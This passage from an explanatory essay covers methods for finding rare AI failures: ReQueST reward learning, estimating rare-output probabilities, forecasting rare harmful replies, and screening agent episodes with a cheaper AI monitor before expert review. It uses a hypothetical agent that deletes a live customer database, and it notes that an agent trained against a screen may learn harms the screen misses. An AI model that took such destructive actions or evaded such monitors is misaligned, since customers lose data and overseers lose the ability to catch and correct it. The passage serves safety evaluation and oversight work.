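- behaviour unlike anything labelled so far.

The user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and the reward models train on these labels. After several rounds, the agent plans its actions using the learned rewards.

In one test, the agent had to reach a goal while avoiding a trap. It started far from the trap during training and close to it in the final test. Agents trained with feedback only on places they had visited never learned about the trap, and 75% of their attempts failed. The ReQueST agent, trained with feedback on imaginary positions inside the trap, learned to recognise every unsafe position and never entered one.

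The task suited the method well because the researchers supplied the rules of movement instead of making the system learn them, and a program that knew the right answers stood in for the user. When the agent was tested where it had trained, ReQueST did no better than the ordinary methods, and sometimes did worse. In a car-racing game with a learned model of the environment, unrestricted queries produced images that a person could not interpret, so the researchers kept the imaginary drives realistic. Leaving out the queries about low-reward behaviour hurt the results most in this game, because the car seldom left the road unless the method searched for such cases.

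For the software agent, the developer could write or generate a record in which the agent deletes a live database to free up disk space. An expert could label 100 variations in 100 hours without any customer losing data, and the reward model would have examples of deletion that a random sample might never include. The expert still has to recognise the danger, and the generator has to produce situations close to those the agent will meet. Reddy and colleagues also note that exploring at random to learn the model of the environment may lead to unsafe situations, and they suggest using safe demonstrations or records of past failures instead.

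### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

If a failure occurs once in a billion inputs, a developer who tests 65,000 inputs will almost certainly not see it. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested methods for better estimating such probabilities on small language models with one to four layers. They chose words or word fragments that the models produced with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They ran each model about 4.3 billion times to find the true probabilities, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

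The first approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that make the rare output likely, then corrects for how much rarer those inputs are in ordinary use. Suppose one run in ten produces the output, using inputs that are 100,000 times rarer in ordinary use than in the search. The estimated probability of the output in ordinary use is 0.1/100,000, or 1 in a million.

The second approach, activation extrapolation, estimates how often a rare output occurs without needing an example of one. It records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and splits each record into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample. If the parts are also independent, any first part can be paired with any second part, so 65,536 records yield about 4.3 billion artificial combinations. The estimate is the share of these combinations that would produce the rare output.

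Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation, and both beat random sampling. Wu and Hilton remained interested in extrapolation because some failures are practically impossible to find by search. They give the example of a model that scrambles its input with a cryptographic function. Nobody can find an input that leads to a chosen output, but it is easy to calculate how often that output should appear. A developer could also train a model to lower the estimated probability of a failure that nobody has triggered.

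*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) identifies problems with both approaches. Importance sampling often finds no examples of the rarest outputs and so estimates their probability as zero. Extrapolation tends to overestimate, because parts of a model's activity can be uncorrelated without being independent. The paper proposes splitting a rare event into stages. For the software agent, perhaps one episode in 100 opens the live database's settings, one in 100 of those prepares a deletion, and one in ten of those carries it out. Multiplying these rates gives 1 in 100,000, and each stage is common enough to measure if the developer can restart test episodes from the stage before. The estimate would not include deletions that skip these stages.

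Estimates like these don't need expert labels if a program can recognise the event. But Wu and Hilton studied only outputs of a single word or word fragment, on inputs whose parts were chosen independently, and that setting is very different from an agent working through a long task.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, studied larger models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They measured each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. A query can have a probability of 0.1% even if the model has behaved well every time so far. As a developer tries more queries, the highest probability among them tends to rise in a regular way:

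−log(highest probability) ≈ constant × (number of queries)^(−b)

The researchers fitted this curve to the ten highest probabilities in a small test and extended it to more queries. In the invented example below, the first two rows are measurements and the others are forecasts.

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% |
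| 1,000,000 | 5.4% |

Of the forecasts that used 900 queries to estimate the risk at 90,000, 86% of those about dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

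Having an expert judge 1,000 replies to each of 900 queries would require 900,000 judgments. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this by choosing a specific harmful text and directly reading the model's probability of producing it. Their forecasts assume that the test queries come from the same source as the real ones. If customers start asking for something new, or an attacker adapts to the model's replies, the forecasts may no longer apply.

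### A cheap screen before the overseer

A developer who can't afford to have the expert read every episode can have a cheaper AI model read them all and send the suspicious ones to the expert. Suppose ten of the software agent's 1,000,000 episodes contain a deletion, and the cheaper model flags 90% of those ten and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest.

| | Episodes | Deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5,009 | 9 |
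| Not flagged | 994,991 | 1 |

The expert reads all the flagged episodes and sees nine of the ten deletions. A random sample of 5,000 episodes would contain 0.05 deletions on average, so the screen lets the expert find about 180 times as many deletions per review. The reviews cost about $750,000, plus the cost of running the screen a million times. Labelling enough random episodes to expect nine deletions would cost $135 million. But only about one in 560 flagged episodes contains a deletion, and an expert who has read hundreds of false alarms may miss a real deletion.

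By the time the expert reads these episodes, all ten customers have lost their data, at a cost of $100 million. The screen can prevent later deletions if the developer acts quickly. At 10,000 episodes a day, a deletion happens about every ten days. If the expert reads flagged episodes within a day and the developer then suspends the agent, about 1.2 deletions occur on average before the agent stops, still causing about $12 million of harm. To prevent the first deletion, the developer would have to run the screen before each risky command and make the agent wait for the expert's decision. The screen would then have to assess an unfinished episode, which may be harder.

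The developer also needs to know whether the screen catches 90% of deletions. Planting known examples helps, but if the screen catches nine out of ten of them, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. The planted examples may also be easier to recognise than the agent's own deletions. If training penalises only what the screen flags, the agent may learn to do harm in ways the screen misses, as the Road Runner agent did with the blocker.

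For these reasons, the expert should also label a random share of the unflagged episodes, as OpenAI's October 2026 system does with an AI reviewer. Reading 1,000 of them would add about 20% to the cost of review. A sample of that size has only a 0.1% chance of including the one missed deletion, so it is mainly useful for finding more common problems. If one unflagged episode in 200 writes customers' card numbers to a log file, the sample will include about five such episodes on average and has a 99% chance of including at least one. The random labels also keep the developer from judging the agent's ordinary work by its most suspicious episodes, which are a biased sample.
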